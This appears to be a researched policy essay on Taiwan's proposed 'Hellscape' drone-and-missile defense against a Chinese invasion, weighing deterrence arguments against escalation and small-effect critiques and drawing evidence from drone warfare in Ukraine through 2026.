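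In the last 5 km, people could choose the targets again. Taiwan's small beaches would force landing craft to approach in waves of about 20. At 15 knots the run would take nearly 11 minutes, though a fast hovercraft could do it in under three. Soldiers on shore could pick out individual craft and use terminal guidance to counter jamming, as Ukrainian crews already do with varying success. Craft that reached the beach would have to stop to unload, and every wreck would take up space the next wave needed.

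### What a raid could do

Pettyjohn and Campbell quantify a single raid in the plan's outer layer. Taiwan fires 100 one-way drones, similar to Russia's Geran, and 50 Harpoons without satellite navigation or in-flight updates. They multiply the number of weapons by four probabilities, a method RAND used in 2009.

| | Drones | Harpoons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that the weapon works | 50% | 90% |
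| Chance that it gets through the defenses and hits | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that no other weapon has already hit the same ship | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the hit disables or sinks the ship | 20% | 70% |
| **Ships damaged** | **2.5** | **7.9** |

The raid damages about ten ships, but the drones damage only two or three of them. On these figures it takes 40 drones, or a little over six Harpoons, to damage one ship. Many of the damaged ships would be mission kills, still afloat but unable to do their task. Losing them for a few days might be enough to stall the landing.

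In 2020 the U.S. State Department approved the sale of 400 Harpoons and 100 coastal launchers to Taiwan. At 50 missiles a raid, Taiwan could mount eight raids, which together with 800 drones would damage about 80 ships if every launcher survived. If Chinese strikes destroyed half of the launchers along with their missiles, Taiwan could mount four raids and damage about 40. China's navy has more than 140 major surface warships, in addition to transports, requisitioned civilian vessels and militia boats. Taiwan also has its own Hsiung Feng anti-ship missiles and in 2025 was reportedly buying 232 more. If those 232 did as well as Harpoons, they would damage about 36 more ships.

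Eighty damaged ships could wreck an invasion or merely slow it, depending on which ships they were. Suppose that 300 vessels sail and 50 of them carry the first wave of troops. Weapons that attack whatever they find would spread their hits across the fleet, so only about 13 of the 80 would be carrying troops. The rest would be escorts, supply ships and decoys. Losing escorts would still hurt China, because the landing craft depend on them for air defense, but a simple count of damaged ships exaggerates how many troops Taiwan would stop.

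The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, including that a slow propeller drone has the same 50% chance of getting through as a Harpoon. If only 10% of the working drones got through, 100 of them would damage half a ship.

The calculation also leaves out the main reason for firing the two weapons together. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the drones to draw fire and leave the defenders out of position when the missiles arrive, yet they add the results as if the attacks happened separately. If the drones raised the Harpoons' chance of getting through from 50% to 70%, the missiles would damage 11 ships instead of about eight. Those three extra ships are more than the drones would hit on their own.

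Drones look better than Harpoon missiles on cost. Harpoons cost $1.4 million each, and it takes nearly $9 million worth of them to damage a ship, so drones are cheaper for the same result as long as they cost less than about $220,000 each. By most estimates a Geran-type drone costs much less than that, although radar seekers and parts from outside China would raise the price.

To damage 80 ships without any Harpoons, Taiwan would need 3,200 long-range drones that had survived the bombardment, and its drone industry is still small. For now, drones in the outer layer can supplement a limited stock of missiles but not replace it. Drones could replace a larger share of the missiles used close to shore, where the targets have weaker defenses and short-range drones are enough, but Pettyjohn and Campbell give no comparable estimate for those layers.

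### How the losses would deter

Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that if the plan works, Chinese leaders will ask whether they can "stomach the operational chaos, massive casualties, and strategic uncertainty" of an invasion. The argument depends on how hard it is to move an army across water and land it in good order, not on Taiwan destroying the fleet.

Losses at sea add up because the PLA would have to reuse the same ships. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed about 156,000 in Normandy on the first day. A ship sunk on its first crossing therefore also can't carry troops on later trips.

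Suppose 100 ships each carry one load per trip, and the same share is lost on every approach. If 90% get through each time, the ships will deliver about 900 loads in total. If 60% get through, they will deliver only 150. Taiwan's defenses would be stopping four times the share of ships on each trip, and China would land only a sixth as much. Civilian ferries could make up some of the gap, but Pettyjohn and Campbell think they would be easy targets until the PLA controlled a beach.

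A landing also depends on the order in which units arrive. Engineers have to clear mines before vehicles can leave the beach, and each wave has to move off before the next one lands. If craft arrive late or in the wrong places, a brigade may have most of its soldiers ashore and still be unable to fight as a unit. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA to handle such disruption badly because its command is centralized and troops who had lost their officers would struggle to improvise. Modest damage at the right moment could therefore do more harm than the number of ships lost would suggest.

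Chinese planners would also have to guess at all these effects. No military has attempted a landing against an enemy with large numbers of precision weapons, so they have no precedent for estimating whether they would lose 10% or 40% of their ships on each trip. Supporters are betting that this uncertainty would hold Beijing back, but a leader who believed that time was running out might accept the risk.

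Another argument for the drones comes from Jervis's distinction between weapons that threaten a neighbor and weapons that only protect their owner. If Taiwan bought thousands of drones that could not reach the mainland from its shore, it would show that it was preparing to defend its beaches.

This argument holds for the layers close to shore but not for the outer one. Pettyjohn and Campbell want attack drones with a range of at least 300 km and explosive boats with a range of about 750 km. Their reason is defensive, since the extra range would let crews launch from many places, including the east coast, and attack from several directions. But weapons with that range could also reach Chinese ports, so they give Beijing no such reassurance.

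### Automatic response as a commitment

Deterrence can fail even when the defender has good weapons, if the attacker thinks the defender will back down. During the Cold War, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued, most fully in *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a government can make a threat more believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin, for example, could not have stopped a Soviet attack. But the attack would have killed American soldiers, and Washington could then hardly have stayed out of the war. Moscow therefore had to decide whether to start a war that neither side could easily stop.

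Autonomous weapons could help Taiwan deter an invasion. The PLA would probably open a war by attacking satellites, networks and headquarters, and it might send airborne troops to seize or kill the island's leaders. These attacks work only if Taiwan's forces stop fighting once they lose contact with their commanders. If dispersed crews have orders to launch when the invasion fleet sails, and their weapons need no further instructions, China gains much less by cutting them off. Beijing also has less hope of frightening the government into holding fire at the last moment.

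Sea mines fit Schelling's idea best. Once Taiwan has mined the approaches to its beaches, Beijing decides whether anyone dies there, because the mines do nothing until its ships enter the minefield. Armed underwater vehicles waiting on the seabed, as in the invasion scenario that opens War on the Rocks' *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026), would work in much the same way. The timing of the minelaying therefore matters a great deal, and Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to make the decision early.

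Aerial drones are a weaker commitment because someone still has to launch them. Hicks insisted on this kind of human role, saying of American policy in The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023) that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force." A commander could decide not to fire, and Chinese leaders may hope to influence that decision. Taiwan could reduce this hope by authorizing junior officers in advance to launch, but then a frightened lieutenant could start the fighting by mistake.

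A commitment must also be visible to the other side, so secret launch orders would not deter. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that Taiwan's defense ministry review its concepts for using drones and publish an unclassified version, partly to show Beijing that the island is ready to defend its beaches. Hicks and Sherman chose to reveal much less about Replicator because they expected China to steal or study whatever it could. Taiwan could follow both examples by publishing the rule for when its crews would fire while hiding the number, location and software of the weapons.

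The plan also poses a difficulty for the United States, whose policy is to avoid committing itself to defend Taiwan. Greggo (2024) raised the problem a month after Paparo's interview, in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?* A commander who publicly describes how he would fight for Taiwan makes American intervention look more likely, although the president remains free to refuse. The plan would commit Washington more firmly if American crews positioned the drones before a war, since Chinese strikes on the launch sites could then kill Americans, as a Soviet attack on West Berlin would have done. If Taiwan's own soldiers launched the drones, as Pettyjohn and Campbell propose, the threat to the fleet would not depend on a decision in Washington.

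## The cases against: escalation risk and small effect

Supporters of Hellscape expect the likely losses to deter Chinese leaders from invading. Some critics argue that autonomous weapons would make war more likely by making a crisis harder to control. Others think drones change much less than either their supporters or their opponents believe. These objections are in tension, since a weapon that hardly matters in battle gives nobody much reason to strike first.

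### The escalation argument

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) is an early and unusually complete version of the escalation argument. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who studies arms control, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, both want an international ban on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, covered much of the same ground in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. His GovAI talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, focuses on how the weapons speed up fighting and reduce human control.

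The argument runs in four steps, and each depends on a premise that might be false.

Autonomous weapons could cause escalation because software reacts faster than people, so a force that waits for a human decision on each shot may lose to one that doesn't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, raised the possibility of a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to control. The argument depends on commanders accepting fighting they can't interrupt.

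Speed makes mistakes more dangerous because people have less time to catch them. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, with software that might take a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and start shooting. During the Cold War, people caught false warnings of nuclear attack because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. This argument depends on the assumption that the other side would respond to an error with force before anyone could explain it.

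Fear of such an attack makes it tempting to shoot first. Swarms are cheap, put no crews at risk and can come from many directions, so the side that moves first might do great damage before the other adjusts. This argument depends on a surprise attack destroying much of what the victim needs to hit back.

Each side buys more of these weapons because the other has them. Autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy, steal or adapt from civilian products. A drone that picks its own targets can also look identical to one that a pilot flies. This argument assumes that governments are reacting to each other, and that they wouldn't buy the same drones anyway for being cheap and useful.

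The steps don't all depend on one another. China and Taiwan could race to buy drones that never malfunction, and striking first could bring an advantage even if people approved every shot. But an arms race makes the other dangers worse. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the U.S. deputy secretary of defense, conceding in 2016 that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" could force Washington to reconsider its own limits.

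Altmann and Sauer's evidence that autonomous weapons could escalate a fight too fast for people to control comes from financial markets. On May 6, 2010, computerized trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, until automatic rules suspended trading. No authority could suspend a fight between two countries in the same way. The comparison is loose, though, because trading programs act on each other's prices all day, whereas most of Taiwan's drones would sit in containers or on trucks until someone launched them. For two swarms to start a war by accident, both sides would have to keep armed drones on patrol near each other with permission to fire. Altmann and Sauer say these dangers would not arise against an opponent without autonomous weapons, but China is developing its own.

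Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that governments will find it politically easier to start wars when they lose machines instead of soldiers. Between well-matched powers, they expect more small clashes that could grow into larger ones. This argument applies poorly to an invasion of Taiwan, which would still put tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers on ships, but much better to grey-zone pressure. When China sent a drone into Taiwan's airspace in January 2026, it risked no pilot, and Taiwan could have shot the drone down without killing anyone.

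### Uncertainty as a brake

Horowitz is less sure than Altmann and Sauer that speed would lead to war. *Article Review 137* (Grauer 2020) summarizes his 2019 article, which argues that fast weapons could give an advantage to the side that strikes first. But a leader who doubts that the weapons will work, or who doesn't know how the enemy has programmed its own to respond, may hesitate. Horowitz thought such weapons were unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term, but was less certain about the long term. He has also warned, in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

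His more recent work deals mainly with nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the alarming and the reassuring views may both be right at different times. People tend to trust a new technology too much and stop checking it for errors. Later they may trust it too little, even after it has improved. He thinks there isn't yet enough evidence to say which effect will dominate in nuclear forces. Taiwan's first autonomous drones would be in the early stage, when their users know least about how they fail.

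Horowitz also expects some restraint, because militaries want weapons that work and leaders usually dislike limiting their own choices in a crisis. If that is true in Taipei, software is less likely to draw Taiwan into an accidental war. But the same reluctance makes automatic launch orders less promising as a commitment.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to limit the damage from accidents. It would be modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters, and governments would share information about where they deploy autonomous systems. Extending it to Taiwan's own drones would be hard, because Beijing refuses official dealings with the government in Taipei. A Chinese–American agreement could therefore cover Admiral Paparo's version of Hellscape but not the one that Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to build.

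### Leaving a line to machines

Autonomous weapons could also deter by guarding a line that an attacker knows it must not cross. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023), Steven Sacks, a Marine Corps reserve officer, works out when this would be stable. In his scenario, a defender closes off an area of sea with autonomous weapons programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance, and crewed ships then approach. The outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has convinced the attacker that they will.

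| | The attacker believes the weapons will work | The attacker is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons behave predictably** | "Tripwire deterrence": both sides know what crossing the line would bring. This is the most stable case. | "Single-side uncertainty": the attacker may gamble against a defense that does work. |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | "Tripwire bluff": the line holds until the attacker learns the truth. | "Brinkmanship deterrence": neither side knows what will happen. |

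Steven Sacks concludes that the United States should test such weapons more openly, since secrecy keeps an opponent in the right-hand column. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If striking first also gives an advantage, China and the United States end up in the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds. Sacks suggests that openness has another benefit, because a rival that sees one new weapon may suspect that better ones are hidden.

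He treats predictability as something a defender can establish by testing. In the strait, predictability would depend heavily on Chinese jamming and decoys, which Taiwan can only guess at, and public tests would help the PLA improve both. The rule in his scenario is also too crude for the strait in peacetime. Weapons that attack every foreign vessel would sink merchant ships, and a government that has promised not to fire first could not leave them switched on while Chinese coast-guard cutters sail nearby. A marked minefield off the landing beaches in wartime is closer to what he has in mind.

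The danger Sacks describes seems greatest at the start of a war. Chinese military writers discuss using limited force as a warning, and the PLA's theory of victory relies on controlling escalation. Suppose China sank one Taiwanese patrol boat to frighten the government into talks. Officers in Taipei might recognize the sinking as a warning, but software programmed to respond to attacks would treat it as an attack. Sacks cites wargames in which machines were worse than people at interpreting signals. He also describes a Chinese concept called latent warfare, in which autonomous weapons wait near important targets and attack when a war begins. If Taiwan found one of these weapons outside the port of Kaohsiung, it would have to guess how many others there were and whether China was about to activate them.

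### A closing window in the strait

Most of the escalation literature is about great powers in general. The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (June 2025), an essay, applies it to Taiwan and argues mainly that Taiwan's drones could bring on the attack they are meant to prevent. As the arsenal grows, China has less time before its older advantages, such as its missiles, can no longer overwhelm the defense, so Beijing may prefer to act early.

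The essay's estimate that Taiwan's drone capability would peak around 2025 or 2026 was far too early, because the government's proposed drone budget runs to 2033. A slower buildup gives Beijing more time to attack before it is complete, but less reason to hurry. The argument that a buildup encourages an early attack also applies to any other improvement in Taiwan's defenses, including mines and bunkers, so on its own it would count against defending the island at all. It holds only if Chinese leaders expect Taiwan to gain strength faster than China does, and China's fleet and drone industry are also growing.

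The Diplomat cites an April 2025 exercise, in which the aircraft carrier *Shandong* came within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan's coast, as evidence that Beijing feels threatened. But China had been sending more ships and aircraft across the median line since 2022, when the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei. Drones are at most one of several possible reasons for the exercise.

The essay has a better argument about what happens once a crisis starts. Drone crews can survive a bombardment only if they have already left their depots, so Taiwan would want to scatter them early. Chinese intelligence might see trucks carrying weapons at night and conclude that Taiwan was about to attack. Both sides would then have less time for diplomacy. The essay adds that officers who have invested heavily in drones may press to use them early.

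How long that danger lasts depends on how Taiwan organizes its forces. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist whose work Grauer reports, argues that crises are especially unstable when a military relies on a central information network that an enemy could knock out. An enemy has less to gain from striking first against forces with more scattered networks. Hidden crews with self-guiding drones are close to that safer arrangement once they are in position, so most of the risk falls in the days when they are moving. If Taiwan routinely moved its crews in peacetime, Beijing could infer much less from a move during a crisis.

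### The case for a small effect

The best-known academic case that drones change little is *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, published in *International Security* in 2022. It rejects the common claims that drones favor the attacker, narrow the gap between strong and weak states, and end close combat. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which each side tries to detect the other without exposing itself. Drones are subject to the same contest. Air defenses can shoot them down, jammers can cut their links, and drones need support from other forces to do well.

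Calcara and his co-authors tested the theory on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Nagorno-Karabakh is the hardest case for them, because Azerbaijan's drones destroyed many Armenian vehicles there in 2020. But much of Armenia's air defense was old and badly suited to finding drones, so its weakness explains the losses as much as the drones' capability does. On this reasoning, Taiwan's drones would face a much tougher opponent in a Chinese fleet with modern radars, jammers and several layers of missiles.

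Stacie Pettyjohn reached a milder conclusion in *Evolution Not Revolution*, her February 2024 study of drones in Ukraine for the Center for a New American Security. She found that drones had made it harder, but not impossible, to gather troops or surprise an enemy, and that they worked best alongside older weapons, especially artillery. Two years later she co-wrote the center's *Hellscape* report. The two reports conflict less than their titles suggest, since she estimated that missiles would do about three-quarters of the damage in a raid on a Chinese fleet.

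Calcara and his co-authors studied wars in which large reusable drones played a leading part, all fought before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pettyjohn wrote before either army in Ukraine was using FPV drones by the million and while terminal guidance was still rare. Neither work can show what cheap drones do now, though the reasoning about hiding and finding still applies to new types.

The editors of the journal issue that carried Horowitz's article held a more general version of the small-effect position. Grauer quotes their view that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict." In the same issue, Caitlin Talmadge, an American scholar of nuclear strategy, examined new weapons and command systems in the Cold War. She found that they rarely created pressure to escalate on their own, although they could strengthen pressure that came from politics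 or military plans. The political dispute over Taiwan is already severe, so weapons that only strengthen existing pressures could still matter a great deal there.

The Diplomat adds a naval objection, drawing on the analyst Joshua Tallis. Cheap drones succeed on land partly because armies can replace them quickly. Ships fight over longer distances, need larger warheads to hurt each other and can't easily reload at sea. Drones with enough range and protected communications for naval combat would no longer be cheap. Reloading is a bigger problem for American ships than for Taiwan, which can launch from shore and resupply by truck. The need for larger warheads affects both, and Pettyjohn and Campbell likewise rated a drone hit as far less damaging than a Harpoon hit.

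### Hutto's political objection

Wes Hutto, who teaches at a U.S. Air Force graduate school, accepts that Hellscape is a clever military plan but doubts that Taiwan will carry it out. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that governments buy fighters, tanks and large warships partly to show that they are sovereign states. Few countries recognize Taiwan, so it has a special reason to want a military that looks like other countries'. Taiwan has several hundred fighters and more than 1,000 armored vehicles, but only four minelayers and fewer than 50 of the larger long-endurance drones. Hutto thinks only a great shock, such as the complete loss of American protection, might change these priorities, and by then it could be too late.

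Hutto also sees a political obstacle. The Democratic Progressive Party holds the presidency and the Kuomintang controls the legislature, and they disagree about how to defend the island and even how serious the Chinese threat is. Hutto fears that full preparation would turn Taiwan into an armed camp, which would be hard to win support for in a country that lived under martial law until 1987. Comparisons with Ukraine may not help either, because Ukraine's successful defense has meant years of destruction at home.

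Hutto also considers a PLA landing, after which Taiwan would need many civilians willing to fight. He cites survey research in which Taiwanese who lacked confidence in their military were less willing to resist, especially if they didn't expect American troops. A plan that replaces familiar weapons with drones and assumes no American help might therefore make people less willing to fight. The research can't show that it would, because nobody surveyed people before and after such a change. Visible preparations on the beaches might raise confidence instead.

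The government's proposed drone budget suggests that its priorities are less fixed than Hutto believes. A fair test of his view is whether the legislature funds the drones and the army trains to use them. His argument also doesn't apply to Paparo's plan, because American forces could deploy drones without any change in Taiwan's military culture.

Hutto concludes that deterrence depends mainly on the United States, which should promise clearly to defend Taiwan. But most of his evidence is about why Taiwan won't build the drone defense, and little of it is about what Chinese leaders fear. An American promise could also fail if Beijing expected Washington to back down or thought China could win before help arrived. Hutto doesn't treat drones and American protection as strict alternatives, because he expects Taiwan to need American resources to field enough drones.

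### Where the positions part

Five questions separate the people who think drones make war in the strait less likely from those who expect more war or little change.

1. Do drones help the defender? Hellscape's supporters need attackers to suffer more as drones spread. Calcara and his co-authors would expect the more skilled side to benefit, whether it is attacking or defending.

2. Does the benefit survive jamming? If drones become useless when their links fail, Taiwan loses most of its outer layer. If onboard software lets them keep hunting, the defense holds up, but Taiwan also acquires the kind of weapon that worries Altmann and Sauer. A drone that always needs a pilot is less likely to start a war by mistake and less likely to stop a fleet.

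3. Does it carry over to the sea? Ships are harder to disable than trucks and carry better defenses. On the other hand, they can't dig in or hide among trees, and an invasion fleet has to come to a small number of beaches.

4. Does Beijing believe it? An effective defense that Chinese leaders dismiss would kill many of their soldiers without having deterred them. Outsiders have less evidence on this than on any of the other questions, and leaders' beliefs could change quickly after a war elsewhere.

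5. Do speed, error and the gains from striking first outweigh the deterrence? Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a deliberate invasion over ten years is 10% and drones cut it to 6%. They would still make war less likely overall unless they added more than four percentage points to the chance of an unintended one. If the chance of invasion were only 2% to begin with, the same proportional cut would save less than one point, and a small rise in accidents or panic could cancel it. People who agree about the weapons can therefore disagree about buying them, because they disagree about how likely China is to attack.

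## What drones have done to attack and defense on land in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether drones help the defender. Within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies were using small drones by the million. But Russia has done most of the attacking and has far more people to draw on, so it is hard to separate the effects of drones from the characteristics of one army.

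The effect also varies with distance from the front. At the front line, small drones hunt soldiers and vehicles. From about 20 to 200 km behind it, larger ones attack the roads, depots and air defenses that support the troops. Farther back, long-range drones hit cities, refineries and factories.

### The front line

Small drones now cause most of the casualties. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, estimates that they cause about 80% of casualties and account for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys. The Kyiv Independent's May 2026 analysis, *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, also gives 80% for casualties. Zagorodnyuk's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) reports that drone units inflict over 80% of enemy casualties with only a fifth of Ukraine's personnel.

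None of them explains its counting method. The figures probably share a Ukrainian origin, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Drones also film their strikes, which makes their victims easier to count than soldiers who step on mines at night.

Soldiers use "kill zone" to mean the strip along the front where drones spot and attack almost anything that moves. It has no fixed width. A Ukrainian soldier told Molloy that a modified commercial quadcopter can fly 15 km out and back when jamming allows. In the summer and fall of 2025, Russian crews used the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood, to hit vehicles an average of 20 to 50 km behind the line, according to *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the war. These ranges suggest a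 belt of roughly 15 km on each side where any movement is risky, and sparser coverage out to about 50 km, where drones patrol particular roads.

Attackers used to gather tanks and infantry near the front and send them forward together. Drones now find such groups early, so Russia relies more on small parties of infantry that try to slip between Ukrainian positions. Some get through but struggle to bring up supplies or reinforcements. Around the town of Kupiansk, Ukrainian troops often surrounded them, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank.

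Russia still gained ground through 2025. Its net gain in 2026 was only about 120 km² by early November, according to the Lithuanian news article *Vos 120 kv. kilometrų nuo metų pradžios* (15min, 2026). That was a thirtieth of the 2025 gain, which implies about 3,600 km² that year. In September and October Russia lost more ground than it took, and ISW concluded that it had lost the initiative across most of the front, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

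On December 6, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, claimed that his forces had retaken more than 1,200 km² during the year (NV, *Ukrainian forces have reclaimed over 1,200 square kilometers in 2026*, 2026). He put Russia's gains at about 1,700 km², while Moscow claims 6,500 km² (Vivdych, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*, 2026). Ukraine has slowed the Russian advance and reversed it in places, but Russia is still about 500 km² ahead for the year if the 1,700 km² figure does not subtract ground that Russia later lost.

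### Why the figures are hard to check

Counts for the same month can disagree even about which side gained territory. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) gives ISW's figures. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Black Bird Group, a Finnish team that also maps the war, found a Russian loss. Andrei Marochko, a retired officer on the Russian side, claimed a large Russian gain in *Стала известна площадь взятых армией России под контроль территорий в ноябре* (Lenta.ru, 2026).

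| Who counted | What they counted | Result for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marochko, in Lenta.ru | Ground Russia took | About 300 km² |
| ISW, in Smart and Pfarrer | Ground Russia seized or consolidated | Nearly 197 km² |
| ISW, in Smart and Pfarrer | Net change | Russian gain of just under 20 km² |
| Black Bird Group, in Костенко | Net change | Russian loss of 88 km² |

Part of the gap is propaganda, but part of it arises because much of the front has no continuous line. A few soldiers may be hiding in a village that the other side's drones still control, and each mapmaker has to decide who holds it. Russian soldiers who had slipped through earlier could already reach some of the ground in ISW's 197 km².

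Loss figures are less reliable. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. Dividing that by ISW's figure for Russia's net gain gives about 3,400 casualties per square kilometer, while dividing it by the ground Russia seized gives about 350, a tenfold difference. The General Staff also has an interest in reporting a high number. Analysts who count only wrecks visible in photographs avoid that problem, but they miss losses nobody photographed.

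The counts agree that Russia's net gain shrank severalfold in 2026, while Ukraine's estimates of Russian losses rose to records in October and November. Russia therefore lost much more for each square kilometer it gained. This fits the prediction that attackers should suffer greater losses for the ground they take as drones spread. The timing fits less well, because Russia kept advancing as Ukraine's use of drones rose, according to Molloy, from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. The prediction also has to hold when Ukraine attacks, but Ukraine doesn't publish its own losses in comparable detail, so outsiders can't work out how much it loses in counterattacks.

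### The supply area

Interdiction means attacking the roads, railways, bridges and depots that supply an army's front line in order to weaken it. Russia got good at this first. In the summer and fall of 2025, its drone crews made key roads behind the Ukrainian towns of Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole too dangerous for vehicles, ISW reports. They also hunted the ground robots and heavy drones that Ukraine was using to supply isolated troops. Russian infantry infiltrated through the gaps that opened in Ukrainian defenses. ISW judges that the campaign probably made the Russian advances in both areas possible, so here drones helped the attacker.

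Russia's best-known drone unit, Rubicon, concentrated on attacking Ukraine's drone force. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe its attacks on drone crews, jammers and drone-detecting radars up to 40 km behind the front. It finds hidden crews partly by locating the radio signals from their antennas. It reportedly destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. Taiwan's launch crews would have to expect similar attacks.

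Late in 2025 Russia began fitting cheap drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX. By January 2026 the drones were hitting trucks on a main highway up to 100 km behind the front. SpaceX blocked Russian users on February 1, and within weeks Russia was finding it harder to hit supply lines at those distances. The advantage lasted about three months, which fits the view that the balance between attack and defense is dynamic, though it ended because of a company's decision rather than a new Ukrainian weapon.

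Ukraine then built up its own campaign of strikes behind the front. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in early May 2026 that the number of strikes more than 20 km from the front had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. One of the drones involved, the Hornet, costs about $5,000, has a range of up to 200 km and can carry out part of an attack by itself. A comparable Russian drone costs about $68,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, said in the same article that Russia had moved its depots and command posts, which had been 60 to 80 km behind the front, to 100 or 120 km behind it, and sometimes back into Russia.

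Ukrainian strikes also damaged occupied Crimea and the land route to it. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* describes how they hit the bridges at Chonhar, Henichesk and Armiansk, and how trucks waiting to cross a pontoon bridge became easy targets. The pontoon bridges can't carry the heaviest loads.

Interdiction has so far helped whichever side did it better. In principle it should hurt an attacker more, because an advancing army must bring up fuel, shells and fresh troops across exposed ground, while a defender can stock its positions in advance. At Pokrovsk, the defender's advantage lasted only as long as Ukraine could keep its roads open.

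### Deep strikes

Ukraine's reported interception rate for Russian long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to about 80% in October, so about 20 of every 100 drones got through instead of two. Russia had made its Geran drones harder to jam and introduced a jet-powered version that flies too high for many guns. It also sent unarmed decoys along with the armed drones.

By the following spring the defense had partly recovered. Ukraine's air force reported stopping 1,473 of the 1,567 drones that Russia launched on May 13 and 14, 2026, or 94%. An adviser to the defense minister said that interceptor drones, which fly into other drones, had brought down about 30% of the attack drones. One interceptor, the Sting, costs around $2,300, while a basic Russian Shahed-type drone costs at least $35,000. Even if it took three Stings to stop each Shahed-type drone, the defender would spend about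 a fifth as much as the attacker.

The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, since one is for a single raid and the other is a monthly average. The air force counts drones that it "suppressed" as well as those it shot down, and stopping a decoy can raise the rate without protecting anything. Success against drones has also not carried over to ballistic missiles. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses an interception rate of only 10.2% for those.

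The defender has no settled advantage in the air war either. In early December 2026 Russia was intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026). Restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, were hampering Ukraine's air defense, according to *Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km* (Psaropoulos, 2026).

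Ukraine's own long-range drones have met strong defenses too. RUSI researchers, quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025), found that when Ukraine sent 100 to 150 of them at a well-protected Russian site, about ten reached it, and their small warheads often did little lasting damage. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so Ukraine spent between $200,000 and $1.2 million on drones for each one that arrived. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* explains that the others help exhaust the defenses. Ukraine often sends more than 100 along a single route, then follows with cruise missiles or larger drones.

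These results suggest that the hit rate in Pettyjohn and Campbell's hypothetical raid in the Taiwan Strait, where 25 of the 100 drones hit a ship, may be too high. If only ten did, they would damage one ship instead of 2.5. The comparison is rough because drones have to fly for hours over defended land to reach a refinery deep inside Russia. A fleet in the strait would be much closer, but it would be harder to find because it moves.

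Ukraine has since attacked Russian air defenses more heavily. The open-source project Oryx confirmed from photographs that Ukraine destroyed 77 Russian air-defense missile systems and 23 radars in 2025 (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, tracked nearly 80 attacks on air-defense and electronic-warfare systems in March and April 2026. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist, argues in RUSI's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026) that deep strikes forced Russia to spread its air defenses away from the front, which opened the way for mid-range attacks. Destroying more air defenses then made further deep strikes easier.

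Long-range attacks have hurt Russia's economy more than its army's hold on territory. Reuters estimated that they cut Russian oil output by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April 2026, although high oil prices kept revenue above the previous year's. An analysis from the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that Ukraine needs many more powerful munitions before its deep strikes can push Russia toward defeat. In deterrence terms, these attacks are mostly punishment. They take no ground, and after more than four years of war neither side's bombardment had made the other give up.

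### Mines, artillery and manpower

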